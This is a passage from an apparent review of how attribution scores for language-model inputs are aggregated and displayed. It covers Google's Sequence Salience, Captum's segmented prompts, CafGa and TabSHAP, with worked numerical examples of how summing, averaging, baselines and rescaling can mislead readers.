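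The hypothesis also requires people to see bars as shorter than they are, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Biased Average Position Estimates in Line and Bar Graphs*, Xiong, Ceja and colleagues (2019) showed students a set of bars for half a second and asked them to mark the average height. The students overestimated it by about 3% of the display's height. Kang, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Bar Graph Averages*, used a similar task without the tight time limit and found that people underestimated the average of medium and tall bars by about 2% of the axis. Both errors are small. In the earlier rating experiment with coloured words, bars lowered ratings by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whereas a 2% underestimate would lower them by little more than 0.1.

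The estimates for felt predictability don't fit the hypothesis particularly well either. It explains why bars might make a model feel *less* predictable, but most of the gap between the displays came from higher ratings with heat maps. Ratings with bars were only 0.08 points lower than with no explanation. This difference is not significant in the detailed results (p = 0.44), although the text gives p = 0.047 for what appears to be the same comparison. Schuff, Adel and Vu say they can't tell whether heat maps raised the ratings or bars lowered them.

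They nevertheless repeat the advice in Schuff's dissertation to fill the space above each bar with a second colour. Kang and colleagues tested these *cumulative bars* on charts of eight bars. The table shows the average error in pixels on an axis of about 700, with positive numbers for answers that were too low:

| Height of the bars | Plain bars | Cumulative bars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | −1.6 | −10.0 |
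| Medium | +14.2 | +4.8 |
| Tall | +17.6 | +9.3 |

Cumulative bars clearly helped with medium bars, but the improvement was not significant for tall bars. They made estimates worse for short bars, because people now overestimated the average. Kang and colleagues think the longer of the two coloured parts pulls people's answers towards it.

That is a serious drawback for attribution scores. In most texts, a few words have high scores and the rest are close to zero, so most bars would be short, with a long stretch of the second colour above them. If the results carry over, cumulative bars would make unimportant words look more important than they are, so the recommendation is premature.

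### Two different kinds of bar

The two experiments tested different bar designs, so they are not two results against the same display. The bars in the medical abstracts were horizontal and lay under the words, like underlining of varying length. Each started at a different point on the page, so readers lacked the common baseline that is the main reason people read bar charts accurately. An abstract can also have hundreds of words, and that many small bars clutter the page.

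The sentiment experiment seems to have used the same design as the earlier rating experiment by Schuff and colleagues, with vertical bars in a separate area of fixed height. This design makes the scores easier to compare, but readers have to look back and forth between the bars and the words. That takes little effort for a six-word sentence but could be tiresome for a full abstract, which neither experiment tried.

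The advice about cumulative bars applies only to the vertical design, because cumulative bars need a fixed maximum that the second colour can fill. Any problem with bars under words would need a different solution, such as marking only the most important words.

Both designs also keep the words in their original order. Neither experiment included a sorted bar chart like the ones LIME draws beside a text, so their results provide little evidence about such charts.

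## Summing token scores into sentences and paragraphs: Sequence Salience

A sentence or an abstract is short enough to show a score for every word. A *prompt*, the text that tells a language model what to do, can run to thousands of tokens once it contains instructions, examples and documents. Google's Sequence Salience adds up the token scores in each sentence or paragraph and colours each one according to its total. This is much easier to scan than thousands of coloured tokens, but a passage can be dark merely because it is long.

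*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sequence Salience as part of the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), Google's open-source software for inspecting models. Google also offers it to developers who work with Gemma, its family of open models, in *Using LIT with Gemma*.

### How the tool builds a heat map

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. A developer therefore has to choose which part of the output to explain:

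1. The developer enters a prompt and runs the model.
2. The developer selects part of the output, such as one sentence.
3. The software computes a score for every earlier token, in the prompt and in the output so far.
4. It groups the tokens into words, sentences, lines or paragraphs.
5. It adds up the scores in each segment.
6. It adjusts the colour scale to these totals and colours the text, with darker colours for higher totals.

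The developer can then edit the prompt, run the model again and compare the new map with the old one. They can also supply a different output and ask which parts of the prompt would have made that output more likely.

### Gradient norm and gradient-times-input

The software offers two kinds of token score, both based on *gradients*. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The gradient for a token measures how fast the output changes as each of those numbers changes.

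The *gradient norm* is the length of this list of slopes. *Gradient-times-input* multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

$$\text{gradient norm}_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}\hat{y} \rVert_2 \qquad\qquad \text{gradient-times-input}_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\hat{y}$$

Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of token *i*, and *ŷ* measures how strongly the model favours the selected output, for example by its log-probability.

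Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difference. Suppose a token's gradient is (0.3, −0.4). Its norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, whatever the embedding. If the embedding is (2, 1), gradient-times-input is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. If the embedding is (1, 2), it is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5.

Only gradient-times-input scores can be negative. According to the Learning Interpretability Tool's *Components and Features* page, a negative score suggests that the prediction would be stronger without the token. The gradient norm shows that the output is sensitive to a token, but not in which direction.

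Both scores are fast to compute because they don't require thousands of altered inputs, whereas LIME often does. Speed matters in a tool that redraws the map after every edit. But the calculation needs access to the model's internals, so it won't work for a model available only through a company's online service.

Gradients also describe tiny changes to an embedding, whereas developers add or delete whole words. Tenney and colleagues concede that most such methods "do not causally predict model behavior", but consider them useful guides to what is likely to matter. Earlier work they cite found mixed results depending on the model and task, and recommended the gradient norm as a good default.

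### Sum, mean or maximum

Neither score was designed for whole sentences, so the software needs a rule for aggregation. Sequence Salience uses the sum. The table compares it with two alternatives for three hypothetical segments:

| Segment | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.30 |
| B | twelve tokens of 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
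| C | one token of 0.60, eleven of 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The sum ranks B above A, even though every token in A has a higher score than any token in B. The mean ranks A far above B. With gradient norms, adding a token to a segment never lowers the sum, so summing favors longer segments.

B and C have the same sum and mean, even though all of C's influence comes from a single token. A developer looking at a sentence-level map can't tell them apart without switching to the word or token level.

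The sum isn't simply a mistake, because it answers a sensible question. For gradient-times-input, it approximates how much the output would lose if the embeddings of the whole segment shrank to zero:

$$\hat{y}(\text{full input}) - \hat{y}(\text{segment set to zero}) \approx \sum_{i \in \text{segment}} x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}\hat{y}$$

The approximation is good only if the model behaves almost linearly over that range, which is a strong assumption for a language model. Still, a developer deciding whether to delete a paragraph cares about its total effect, and twelve weak tokens can together have a larger effect than three stronger ones.

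For gradient norms, the sum has a looser meaning. It is roughly the most the output could change if every embedding in the segment moved one unit in the direction that affects the output most. Longer segments tend to have larger sums because they contain more embeddings.

The mean is more useful for finding where influence is concentrated. Someone shortening a prompt to save money might want to cut the passages that contribute least per token, so they would cut B before A.

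### How opposite effects disappear

Suppose the model has written "Not suitable for you" about a quiche, and the prompt contains the sentence "It contains eggs, but the chef can leave them out." With gradient-times-input, "contains eggs" might score +0.4, because it supports the verdict, and "leave them out" −0.4. If the other words score zero, the total is

(+0.4) + (−0.4) = 0

The sentence gets no colour, just like one the model ignored, even though removing either half could change the verdict considerably. Zero may be a fair estimate of the effect of deleting the whole sentence, but it is a poor guide to how the model used it. The mean has the same problem because it is zero whenever the sum is zero.

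Gradient norms can't cancel in this way because they are never negative. But a map of them would show the sentence as dark without showing that its two halves push in opposite directions. The software could avoid both problems by showing two totals for each segment, here 0.4 for the verdict and 0.4 against it.

### Why group tokens at all?

Tenney and colleagues give two main reasons. People think about prompts in terms of instructions, examples and steps, and tokens don't correspond to any of these. The usual display also puts each token in a separate box, which disrupts the spacing and line breaks that help people navigate a long text. Sequence Salience instead colours running text that looks almost like the original prompt. Developers can switch to token boxes for a more precise but less readable view.

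There is some evidence that word-level maps work less well for long texts. In *PromptExp*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented a similar tool that sums token scores. Ten developers rated its word-level explanations for five prompts at 4.2 out of 5 on average. A 33-word prompt got only 3.5, and one developer said the results can be hard to interpret when there are many tokens. Dong and colleagues see this as a reason to offer larger units, but the developers did not rate sentence-level maps of the same prompts.

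Scores for larger units may also match human judgement better. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024), the correlation between a model's attribution scores and one person's ratings of importance was 0.31 for words and 0.66 for phrases. Removing single words often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which probably makes the word scores noisier. However, these correlations don't measure faithfulness, since a model may rely on words that people consider unimportant.

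Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* asked for more selective highlighting, but colouring a whole sentence because of one word in it makes the highlighting less selective.

### Length counts twice in running text

Tenney and colleagues admit that in running text "long segments will look more important than implied by their scores", and that summing over many tokens may have a similar effect. In Sequence Salience, these two problems reinforce each other. Segment B is longer than A, so its total is higher and its colour covers a larger area.

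If all tokens have the same width, B covers four times the area of A. Multiplying the strength of the colour by the area gives a rough measure of how much colour each segment has on the page:

| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour shows the sum | 0.50 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.60 × 12 = 7.2 |
| Colour shows the mean | 0.167 × 3 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 |

When text is shaded by summed scores, B has almost five times as much colour as A, although its sum is only 20% higher. Shading by the mean makes the total amount of colour match the sums, and the shade shows how concentrated the influence is. This is a reason to colour running text by the mean, even for a developer who cares about total influence.

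This depends on how readers weigh shade against area, though. In the rating experiments on short sentences, shade mattered far more than word length, but those experiments did not include blocks of colour covering several lines.

Tenney and colleagues say that "anecdotal evaluation" suggests the bias isn't a major issue, because short segments such as punctuation don't get high scores and the important segments are still easy to spot. This is not very reassuring, because a sum that favoured long segments would also give short ones low scores. The concern is that long passages may look important when they aren't, and checking for that would require knowing which passages mattered. The paper reports no controlled user study.

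Developers can also adjust the colour intensity, either to emphasise the strongest segments or to bring out differences in a pale map. Depending on the setting, the same scores can make it look as if one sentence decided the prediction or as if the whole prompt influenced it.

### A wrong example in a restaurant prompt

In the paper's main case study, an imaginary developer wants a model to recommend dishes. The prompt contains three examples for the model to imitate, a technique called *few-shot prompting*. Each example lists a customer's likes and dislikes, a dish, a short analysis and a recommendation.

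The developer tests the prompt on quiche lorraine for a customer who likes cheese and can't eat eggs. The model correctly identifies that the dish contains eggs, but then recommends trying it even though the customer might not like it.

To find out why, the developer selects the recommendation and colours the prompt by sentence. One of the darkest lines is the analysis of an onion soup: "It has cooked onions in it, which you don't like." The next line of that example still recommends the soup. After the developer corrects this line, the model gives a suitable answer for the quiche.

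The map was useful here, but the dark line was correct, and the developer found the mistake by reading on. In the version of this case in the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, the darkest line was the harmless instruction at the top of the prompt, so a developer who looked only there would have missed the mistake. The prompt has only three examples, so a developer might have found the mistake just as quickly by proofreading all of it.

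The onion soup line may be dark partly because it is long. It has ten words after its label, more than any other line in the three examples, while the faulty recommendation below it has five. Length can't explain the entire map, because the instruction is even darker and has only seven words. Neither the paper nor the tutorial gives scores per token, so we can't tell how much of the line's colour comes from its length.

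The tutorial describes the map as largely the same after the correction, even though the model's answer had changed. A map that hardly differs between a faulty prompt and a corrected one can't show whether a prompt is faulty. The good evidence in this case is that the developer changed one line and saw a different answer.

A follow-up shows the reverse. The developer adds two principles to the prompt, one on brevity and one on being clear about whether a dish suits someone with a dietary restriction. The model now writes "Not suitable for you", and the map shows strong influence from the second principle. That principle is the relevant one, but at 18 words it is also twice as long as the other.

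The tutorial then moves both principles from before the examples to after them. The salience map changes greatly, with colour spread over all the analyses and the relevant principle, but the recommendation stays much the same. So either the map or the answer can change while the other stays nearly the same.

### A tidier map and the same wrong answer

The arithmetic case shows that a focused salience map does not prove the model reasoned well. A snack booth takes in $1,000 over five days and has costs of $105. The prompt includes all the intermediate results, so the model only has to do the final subtraction. It sets up the subtraction correctly but answers $995 instead of $895.

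The word-level map for this answer is diffuse, with similar colours on the numbers in the subtraction and on all the earlier results. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial suggests that the model "isn't quite sure what to pay attention to". But the map for the correct answer, which the developer can also select, looks much the same, so the diffuse pattern doesn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

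The developer suspects that the calculator notes in the prompt are contributing to the model's error and removes them. The new map concentrates much more strongly on the two numbers to be subtracted and the results they came from, but the model still gets the answer wrong. A larger version of Gemma also gets it wrong and produces a similar map.

A high gradient score shows that the output is sensitive to a number, but not that the model subtracts it correctly. A salience map can help a developer check whether a model is using the relevant information. If it is and the answer is still wrong, the problem is probably something else. Tenney and colleagues sensibly conclude, for example, that the model has trouble with arithmetic and may need a calculator.

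The more intense map doesn't necessarily have higher scores either, because the software may use per-example scaling.

### CAGE averages instead

Another difficulty is that when a model works through a problem step by step, its final answer may depend mainly on the step before it and only indirectly on the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which traces this indirect influence by multiplying the influence scores along each chain from the prompt to the answer and adding up the results.

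CAGE usually works with sentences. When a method scores tokens, CAGE measures the influence of one sentence on another by averaging the scores of all pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. For a 12-token sentence and a later four-token sentence, it averages 48 scores. CAGE then sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.

Suppose that segments A and B are the only text before a generated sentence. The choice of rule changes their shares considerably:

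| Rule | Share of A | Share of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.167 ÷ 0.217 = 77% | 23% |
| Sum | 0.50 ÷ 1.10 = 45% | 55% |

The difference carries over into later steps because CAGE multiplies these shares along each chain.

Averaging removes the automatic advantage of long sentences but doesn't prevent cancellation. CAGE averages the raw scores before it removes negative values, so +0.4 and −0.4 still give zero. A sentence with a negative average also gets zero, which hides that it made the output less likely. Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can be informative, but remove them because multiplying them along a chain would make the sign flip back and forth.

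They never compared averaging with summing, so their tests don't show which is better. They did test the other rules on 100 inputs by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how quickly the original output became less likely. For a method that scores tokens by combining attention with gradients, the results on one model were 0.351 with both rules, 0.346 without the rescaling and 0.354 with neither (lower is better). These differences are tiny compared with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the slightly better result without the rescaling contradicts the paper's claim that relaxing either rule consistently made things worse.

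### Evidence from later studies

Averaging can hide strong evidence that is concentrated in a few tokens. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of finding the training documents that taught a model a particular fact. They invented the facts, so they knew which documents were right. In one test, scoring documents by all their tokens found only 1% of the right ones, while using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document found 30%. Combining this token selection with a different kind of gradient found all of them.

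Yu and colleagues point out that the usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token it is predicting. The example code for Sequence Salience uses this kind of gradient. If a developer selects a sentence in which the model gave one token a probability of 99% and another 50%, the factors are 0.01 and 0.5. The map would then mostly explain the second token, even if the developer wanted to know about the first.

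The best unit also depends on how the software computes the scores. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) traced 122 claims in a model's replies back to earlier parts of the conversation, using both words and sentences as units. With average attention weights, sentences gave more accurate links, by 0.16 in one set of conversations and 0.13 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. They think this is because attention often spikes on punctuation, which matters less in a longer unit. Words did better with AttnTrace, a method that repeatedly samples parts of the text. The experiment did not include gradient scores.

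Tang and colleagues give a whole message the score of its highest-scoring sentence. Many low-scoring sentences therefore can't add up to a high score, although a long message still has more chances to contain one high-scoring sentence. However, the maximum ignores every score except the highest. In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025), which matches statements to source documents, replacing the paper's own rule with a maximum made results worse by 0.69% to 19.16%. The effect of an average varied between datasets.

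User studies have barely examined this question. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) included a prompt-debugging task modelled on Sequence Salience's restaurant case, with errors hidden in few-shot prompts. Four machine-learning experts chose the most helpful of three heat maps, one with segments chosen by a person and two from automatic methods. They preferred the human segments 64% of the time across all tasks, but only 50% of the time on the prompt-debugging task. The other half of the votes on that task went to PartitionSHAP, the automatic method that did worst overall.

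The experts made at most 40 choices across five kinds of task, so the result for any single task is very weak evidence. They also chose the map that seemed most helpful, which doesn't show that it would help anyone find an error faster. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) reports a larger study with 88 participants, but it compared ways of measuring changes in the output rather than segment sizes.

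Boyle and colleagues offer a fairer way to test explanations with segments of different lengths. They remove the highest-scoring segments first and plot the change in the model's output against the percentage of words removed. If they counted segments instead, an explanation with large segments would look better simply because each step removed more text.

### Avoiding the sum

Some methods score sentences directly instead of adding up token scores. When CAGE uses a method that alters the input, for instance, it replaces a whole sentence and measures the effect. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) also works with sentences from the start, on the grounds that tokens are too noisy. Scoring sentences directly avoids the choice between sum and mean, and it measures the combined effect of words that depend on each other. A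 long sentence can still score highly because removing it takes away more information.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a method that scores the sentences first and then the words within the top-ranked sentence. This gives the reader an overview and some detail, with less computation than scoring every word. But Boyle and colleagues note that it can miss important words in lower-ranked sentences.

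A more direct way to correct for length is to compare a passage's score with its own score under a different question. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does this in a case study with a prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight questions that each called for one of them. It measures each paragraph's share of the total attribution and subtracts that paragraph's share for a neutral question. Because the paragraph's length is the same in both cases, the subtraction removes any constant advantage from length. For all eight questions, the relevant paragraph's share was higher than for the neutral question. This was an easy test, since the prompt was artificial and each question had an obvious target, but a developer using Sequence Salience could make the same comparison by running the prompt again with an unrelated question.

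## Prompts divided into named parts and drawn as bars

Sequence Salience scores every token and then adds up the scores. A developer can instead divide the prompt into named segments first and have the software score each one as a whole. A name like "city" or "occupation" makes sense outside its sentence, so it can label a bar just as a table's column name can. The choice between bars and colour therefore depends on the units being scored as well as the type of data.

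### Declaring the parts of a prompt

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Captum, Meta's open-source library of explanation methods, divides prompts into named parts and draws them as bars. The example prompt begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL", adds that he is a lawyer, and ends with "His personal interests include" for the model to continue.

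The simplest units are tokens, but the Captum tutorial points out that the software may split "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m". Separate scores for these pieces mean little, whether a chart shows them as bars or as colours. Whole words are not much better, because changing only "Palm" probably gives the name of a city that doesn't exist in Florida.

The developer therefore turns the prompt into a template with five fields: name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. "Palm Coast" is now one unit with one score.

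Only the fields get scores, because the fixed wording is the same in every version of the prompt. When the tutorial scores the same prompt token by token with integrated gradients, the most important token is "lives", which is part of the fixed wording. Integrated gradients is a different method, so this result doesn't prove that the five bars would miss anything important, but the bars can only show the effects of the listed fields.

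### What stands in for a missing field

Captum scores a field by replacing it with a baseline and measuring how much less likely the output becomes. The simplest method, *feature ablation*, replaces one field at a time:

**score = log-probability of the output with the full prompt − log-probability with the field replaced**

The default baseline is an empty string, so a prompt without the name would start with "lives in Palm Coast". The developer can supply "Sarah", "Seattle" and "doctor" instead, which keeps the sentence natural. The score for "Palm Coast" then measures its effect relative to Seattle. In the tutorial, "Palm Coast" makes golf more likely and hiking less likely, but the effect on hiking might reverse if the baseline were a city with nowhere to hike. The developer can also supply several baselines for each field and average over repeated runs.

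The tutorial groups the city with the state, because replacing the city alone gives "Seattle, FL", and it also groups the name with the pronoun. According to Captum's *Utilities*, the software changes grouped fields together and gives them the same score. The chart has a bar for each field, so the city and the state get two equal bars for one joint effect. A reader who adds up all five bars counts each group's effect twice.

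Feature ablation can also give a score of zero to fields that matter. Suppose the model predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer *or* lives in Palm Coast. Replacing either field alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although replacing both would make golf much less likely. Shapley values, the averages that SHAP is based on, avoid this because they are calculated from combinations of present and absent fields. This takes little computation here because three groups have only eight combinations.

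### Bars for the whole output, a grid for each token

A hypothetical template has three fields: "Suggest a {season} dish for a {diet} guest on a {budget} budget." The values are "winter", "vegan" and "tight", and the baselines are "summer", "pescatarian" and "generous". The model outputs "Lentil soup", assumed for simplicity to be two tokens.

With the full prompt, the log-probability is −1.0 for "Lentil" and −0.2 for "soup", or −1.2 in total. With "summer" in place of "winter", the values are −1.1 and −1.4, or −2.5 in total. The score for the season is therefore −1.2 − (−2.5) = +1.3. The same calculation for the other fields might give:

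| | Season: winter | Diet: vegan | Budget: tight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Lentil" | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| "soup" | +1.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Whole output | +1.3 | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Captum has a plot for each level of detail. For the whole output, it draws the bottom row as three vertical bars, which are blue and go up for positive scores, or red and go down for negative ones. The bars are in the same order as the fields in the prompt, not sorted by size. For individual output tokens, it draws the other rows as a coloured grid, with the input parts across the top and the tokens down the side.

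The bars suggest that diet and season matter about equally and that the budget hardly matters. The grid shows that diet explains "Lentil" and season explains "soup". It also shows that the budget has two sizeable effects, which nearly cancel in the total.

Each grid cell also shows its score as a number, so readers don't have to estimate it from the shade. The software scales the shades separately for each example, so the same shade can stand for different scores in two grids.

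Each row's scores are calculated with the earlier output held fixed. The diet scores 0.0 for "soup" because the model has already written "Lentil". Someone who read only that row would miss that the diet is the main reason the dish contains lentils.

The grid also gets large quickly. The tutorial's first grid has 18 input tokens and 15 output tokens, or 270 cells. Grouping the input into five fields would reduce that to 75 cells, but a 500-token answer would still need 2,500.

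Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* notes that LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model, give scores only for the whole output. A developer using either method can therefore draw the bars but not the grid.

### What the bars hide in Dave's case

Miglani and colleagues scored Dave's prompt with Shapley values for the output "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The last column below adds up their scores for the three hobbies:

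| Field | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dave | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | +1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.03 | +0.59 |
| His | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

Miglani and colleagues describe these as effects on probability, but a probability can't rise by more than 1, so they are presumably in log-probabilities, Captum's default. In that case, "Palm Coast" made golf about three times as likely and hiking less than half as likely. No other field had as large an effect on either. Yet its sum is the closest to zero, so it would have the shortest of the five bars. (The real bars would also include effects on the remaining words, such as "playing" and "and".)

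The scores are a little doubtful. The code for this example varies the city and the state separately, so some of the altered prompts put Seattle in Florida. The researchers advise developers to avoid this.

Bars work better in the second example, where the output is the single word "Positive". The prompt asks whether a favourable film review is positive or negative, and each of its four few-shot examples is one feature. All four scores are negative, from −0.04 to −0.28. Surprisingly, the largest reduction comes from "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", the only example labelled positive. A bar chart shows this ranking at once. But the chart explains the prediction for only one review, so it doesn't justify deleting the examples from the prompt.

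Bars also need short labels. Captum cuts them to 50 characters, which here removes the word "Negative" from the end of the first example. When a developer divides an image into segments, which have no names, Captum labels them "image_feature_0", "image_feature_1" and so on. Readers can't tell which segment each label refers to without the image, so the library also offers a heat map over the picture, much as a text heat map shows scores on the text.

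### Segments chosen by the reader: CafGa

CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets users divide the text again after seeing a first explanation. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs, then select a phrase with the mouse to make it a separate segment. CafGa shows the scores as a heat map on the text rather than as bars. This suits segments such as "signature and only dish", which are hard to interpret outside the passage.

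CafGa scores the segments with KernelSHAP. It removes different combinations of segments, asks the model for ten responses to each altered prompt, and checks each response against a rule such as "the answer contains 'no'". If four of the ten responses match, the estimated probability is 0.4. This method works even for a model available only through an online service. The estimates are rough, with a standard error of about 0.16 when the true probability is 0.5. Fitting the scores to many altered prompts averages out some of this noise, but the interactive version limits the number of prompts to keep waiting times short.

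Users can check the result with two curves. The *deletion curve* shows how far the output moves from the original as CafGa removes segments, starting with the highest-scoring, so it should rise quickly. The *insertion curve* shows the same distance as CafGa adds segments to an empty text in the same order, so it should fall quickly.

The area under a curve gives a fidelity score. In the paper's example, a restaurant serves only steak tartare, a customer doesn't want raw meat, and the model correctly advises against the restaurant. A sentence-level map gives the highest scores to the two sentences with the relevant facts. The user wants to know whether the model took into account that tartare was the only dish, so they isolate the phrases stating this. Those phrases score highly, and fidelity rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

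The scores show that the phrases affect the answer, but not how the model combines them. Boyle and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the user confirmed that the model followed the correct reasoning.

Part of the rise in fidelity also comes automatically from using smaller segments. Suppose a 100-word text contains a 20-word sentence, and only four of those 20 words matter. If the sentence is one segment, the deletion curve jumps from 0 to 1 after 20% of the words are deleted, and the area is 0.80. If the four words are their own segment, the curve jumps after 4%, and the area is 0.96. Both explanations include the right words, and the second scores higher only because it is more precise.

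### Can users shape the answer?

Choosing the segments can change the scores themselves, not just their precision. Suppose a restaurant's description says in two places that it serves only raw meat, and either statement is enough for the model. It answers "no" if it sees at least one of them together with the customer's dislike of raw meat, and otherwise it never does. The Shapley values are:

| Segment | Two statements separate | Two statements merged |
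| --- | --- | --- |
| First statement | 0.17 | 0.50 for both together |
| Second statement | 0.17 | |
| Customer's dislike | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The customer's dislike has twice as much influence as the two statements combined when the statements are separate segments, but the same influence when they are merged into one. Both results are correct Shapley values for the same model and text, so a user who wanted to blame the restaurant rather than the customer could merge the statements without falsifying anything.

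Users can also do this by accident. They isolate phrases they already suspect matter, so a phrase they consider irrelevant stays hidden inside a larger segment. Boyle and colleagues offer the curves partly as protection against this *confirmation bias*. The curves help when a user isolates a phrase that has no effect, because removing it won't change the output. They are less useful for finding what the user overlooked. A high fidelity score shows that the chosen phrases matter, but another division of the text might score just as well and give a different explanation.

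The researchers also admit that the check is somewhat circular, since CafGa computes the scores by removing text and then tests them the same way. If the model reacts oddly to text with gaps, this will affect both the scores and the test.

In the first stage of CafGa's user study, six people with machine-learning experience and four without watched an introductory video and then created explanations for five tasks, ranging from classifying restaurant reviews to answering questions about a long article. On a seven-point scale, the experienced group rated CafGa 5.0 for ease of use and 5.8 for helping them understand the model. The novices rated it only 3.0 for ease of use but 6.3 for helpfulness. The study did not test whether participants understood the model correctly.

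In the second stage, four experts compared the segments and preferred the human ones 64% of the time. MExGen, the method from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, got 28% of the votes, and PartitionSHAP got 8%. The preference for human segments was strongest, at 75%, on questions that require combining several facts, probably because people divided the text into complete facts while the automatic methods split phrases.

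This is decent evidence that people make more readable segments. However, people tend to isolate the reasons they themselves would give, and experts with similar expectations will probably find the result convincing. We therefore can't tell from the votes whether an explanation is more faithful or only more agreeable. A better test would use a model with a fault that no participant expects, and check whether people who choose their own segments still find it.

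### A table row written as text

Text is easiest to divide into named parts when it began as a table. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) explains the predictions of a language model that reads each row as a string such as "age:50 workclass:private". Masking only the token "50" would leave "age:" without a value, so TabSHAP removes the whole field, name and value together, and leaves the instructions unchanged. Each score belongs to a column, so the scores would fit an ordinary bar chart.

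TabSHAP measures how similar the model's output probabilities stay when it sees only a set *S* of fields:

$$v(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}}, P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and ln 2 when they don't overlap. A field's raw score is the average of *v* over the sampled sets that include it minus the average over those that don't. This only approximates a Shapley value. With 14 fields, TabSHAP tries at most 800 of the 16,383 possible sets.

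The divergence measures only how much the probabilities change, so a field that makes a high income more likely can get the same score as one that makes it less likely.

TabSHAP then subtracts the lowest raw score from all of them and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the raw scores for three fields are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10:

| Field | Raw score | After subtracting 0.10 | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
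| Education | 0.30 | 0.20 | 91% |
| Age | 0.12 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Sex | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

A bar chart of the final scores would show no bar for sex, although sex has a raw score a third as large as education's. This omission would be a serious problem in an audit for discrimination. The final scores also add up to 1 for every row, so the chart can't show whether the fields affected the prediction a lot or hardly at all.

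To test faithfulness, Chaudhary and colleagues removed up to ten fields from each row, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tracked the probability of the original prediction. They used a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and two datasets, one about income and one about heart disease. They compared TabSHAP's order with a random order and with the order from SHAP scores for XGBoost, a tree-based model. The probability fell fastest with TabSHAP's order. The paper plots these results but doesn't give numbers for the size of the gap.

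These two alternatives are easy to beat. The XGBoost scores explain a different model, so they should do worse unless the two models work in the same way. The models evidently differ somewhat, since their feature rankings on the income data had a correlation of about 0.65. The language model gave more weight to fields with meaningful text, such as occupation, while XGBoost relied more on numbers, such as weekly working hours. The experiment also didn't include a version of TabSHAP that masks single tokens, so it doesn't show that masking whole fields gives more faithful scores. The main support for masking whole fields is the sensible argument that half a field isn't valid input.

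Removing whole fields also creates unusual inputs. If a model was trained on complete rows, removing the age may change its output for reasons that have little to do with age. Substituting another plausible value, as Captum does, would keep the row complete, but the score would then depend on the value chosen.

### One penguin or thirty

A clearly named bar or coloured cell can still mislead if it describes more than one example. *Tabular Feature Attribution*, a tutorial by PAIR, the Google team behind the Learning Interpretability Tool, uses a model that identifies a penguin's species from six features, such as flipper length and body mass. The tool's tabular module computes SHAP scores for a group of penguins and shows the mean, minimum, median and maximum for each feature. It can also colour positive numbers blue and negative numbers red.

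Its Salience Maps module, which it also uses for text, shows scores for only one example at a time. If the user selects five penguins, this module shows scores for the *primary selection*, the one highlighted most strongly in the data table, while the tabular module summarises all five. When both modules are on screen, their scores can differ even though both are correct.

Suppose a user selects three penguins, with A as the primary selection:

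| Feature | A | B | C | Mean | Min | Median | Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipper length | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| Body mass | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The tabular module shows only the last four columns. Flipper length had four times as much influence as body mass on the prediction for penguin A. It also mattered more than body mass for B and C, so its mean of zero doesn't describe any of the three penguins. A user who took the means for an explanation of A's prediction would conclude that body mass mattered and flipper length didn't.

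The minimum and maximum values for flipper length differ widely. PAIR notes that when the user selects a single penguin, all four numbers in each row are the same and match the salience map exactly. If the numbers in any row differ, as they do here, the table must summarize more than one penguin.

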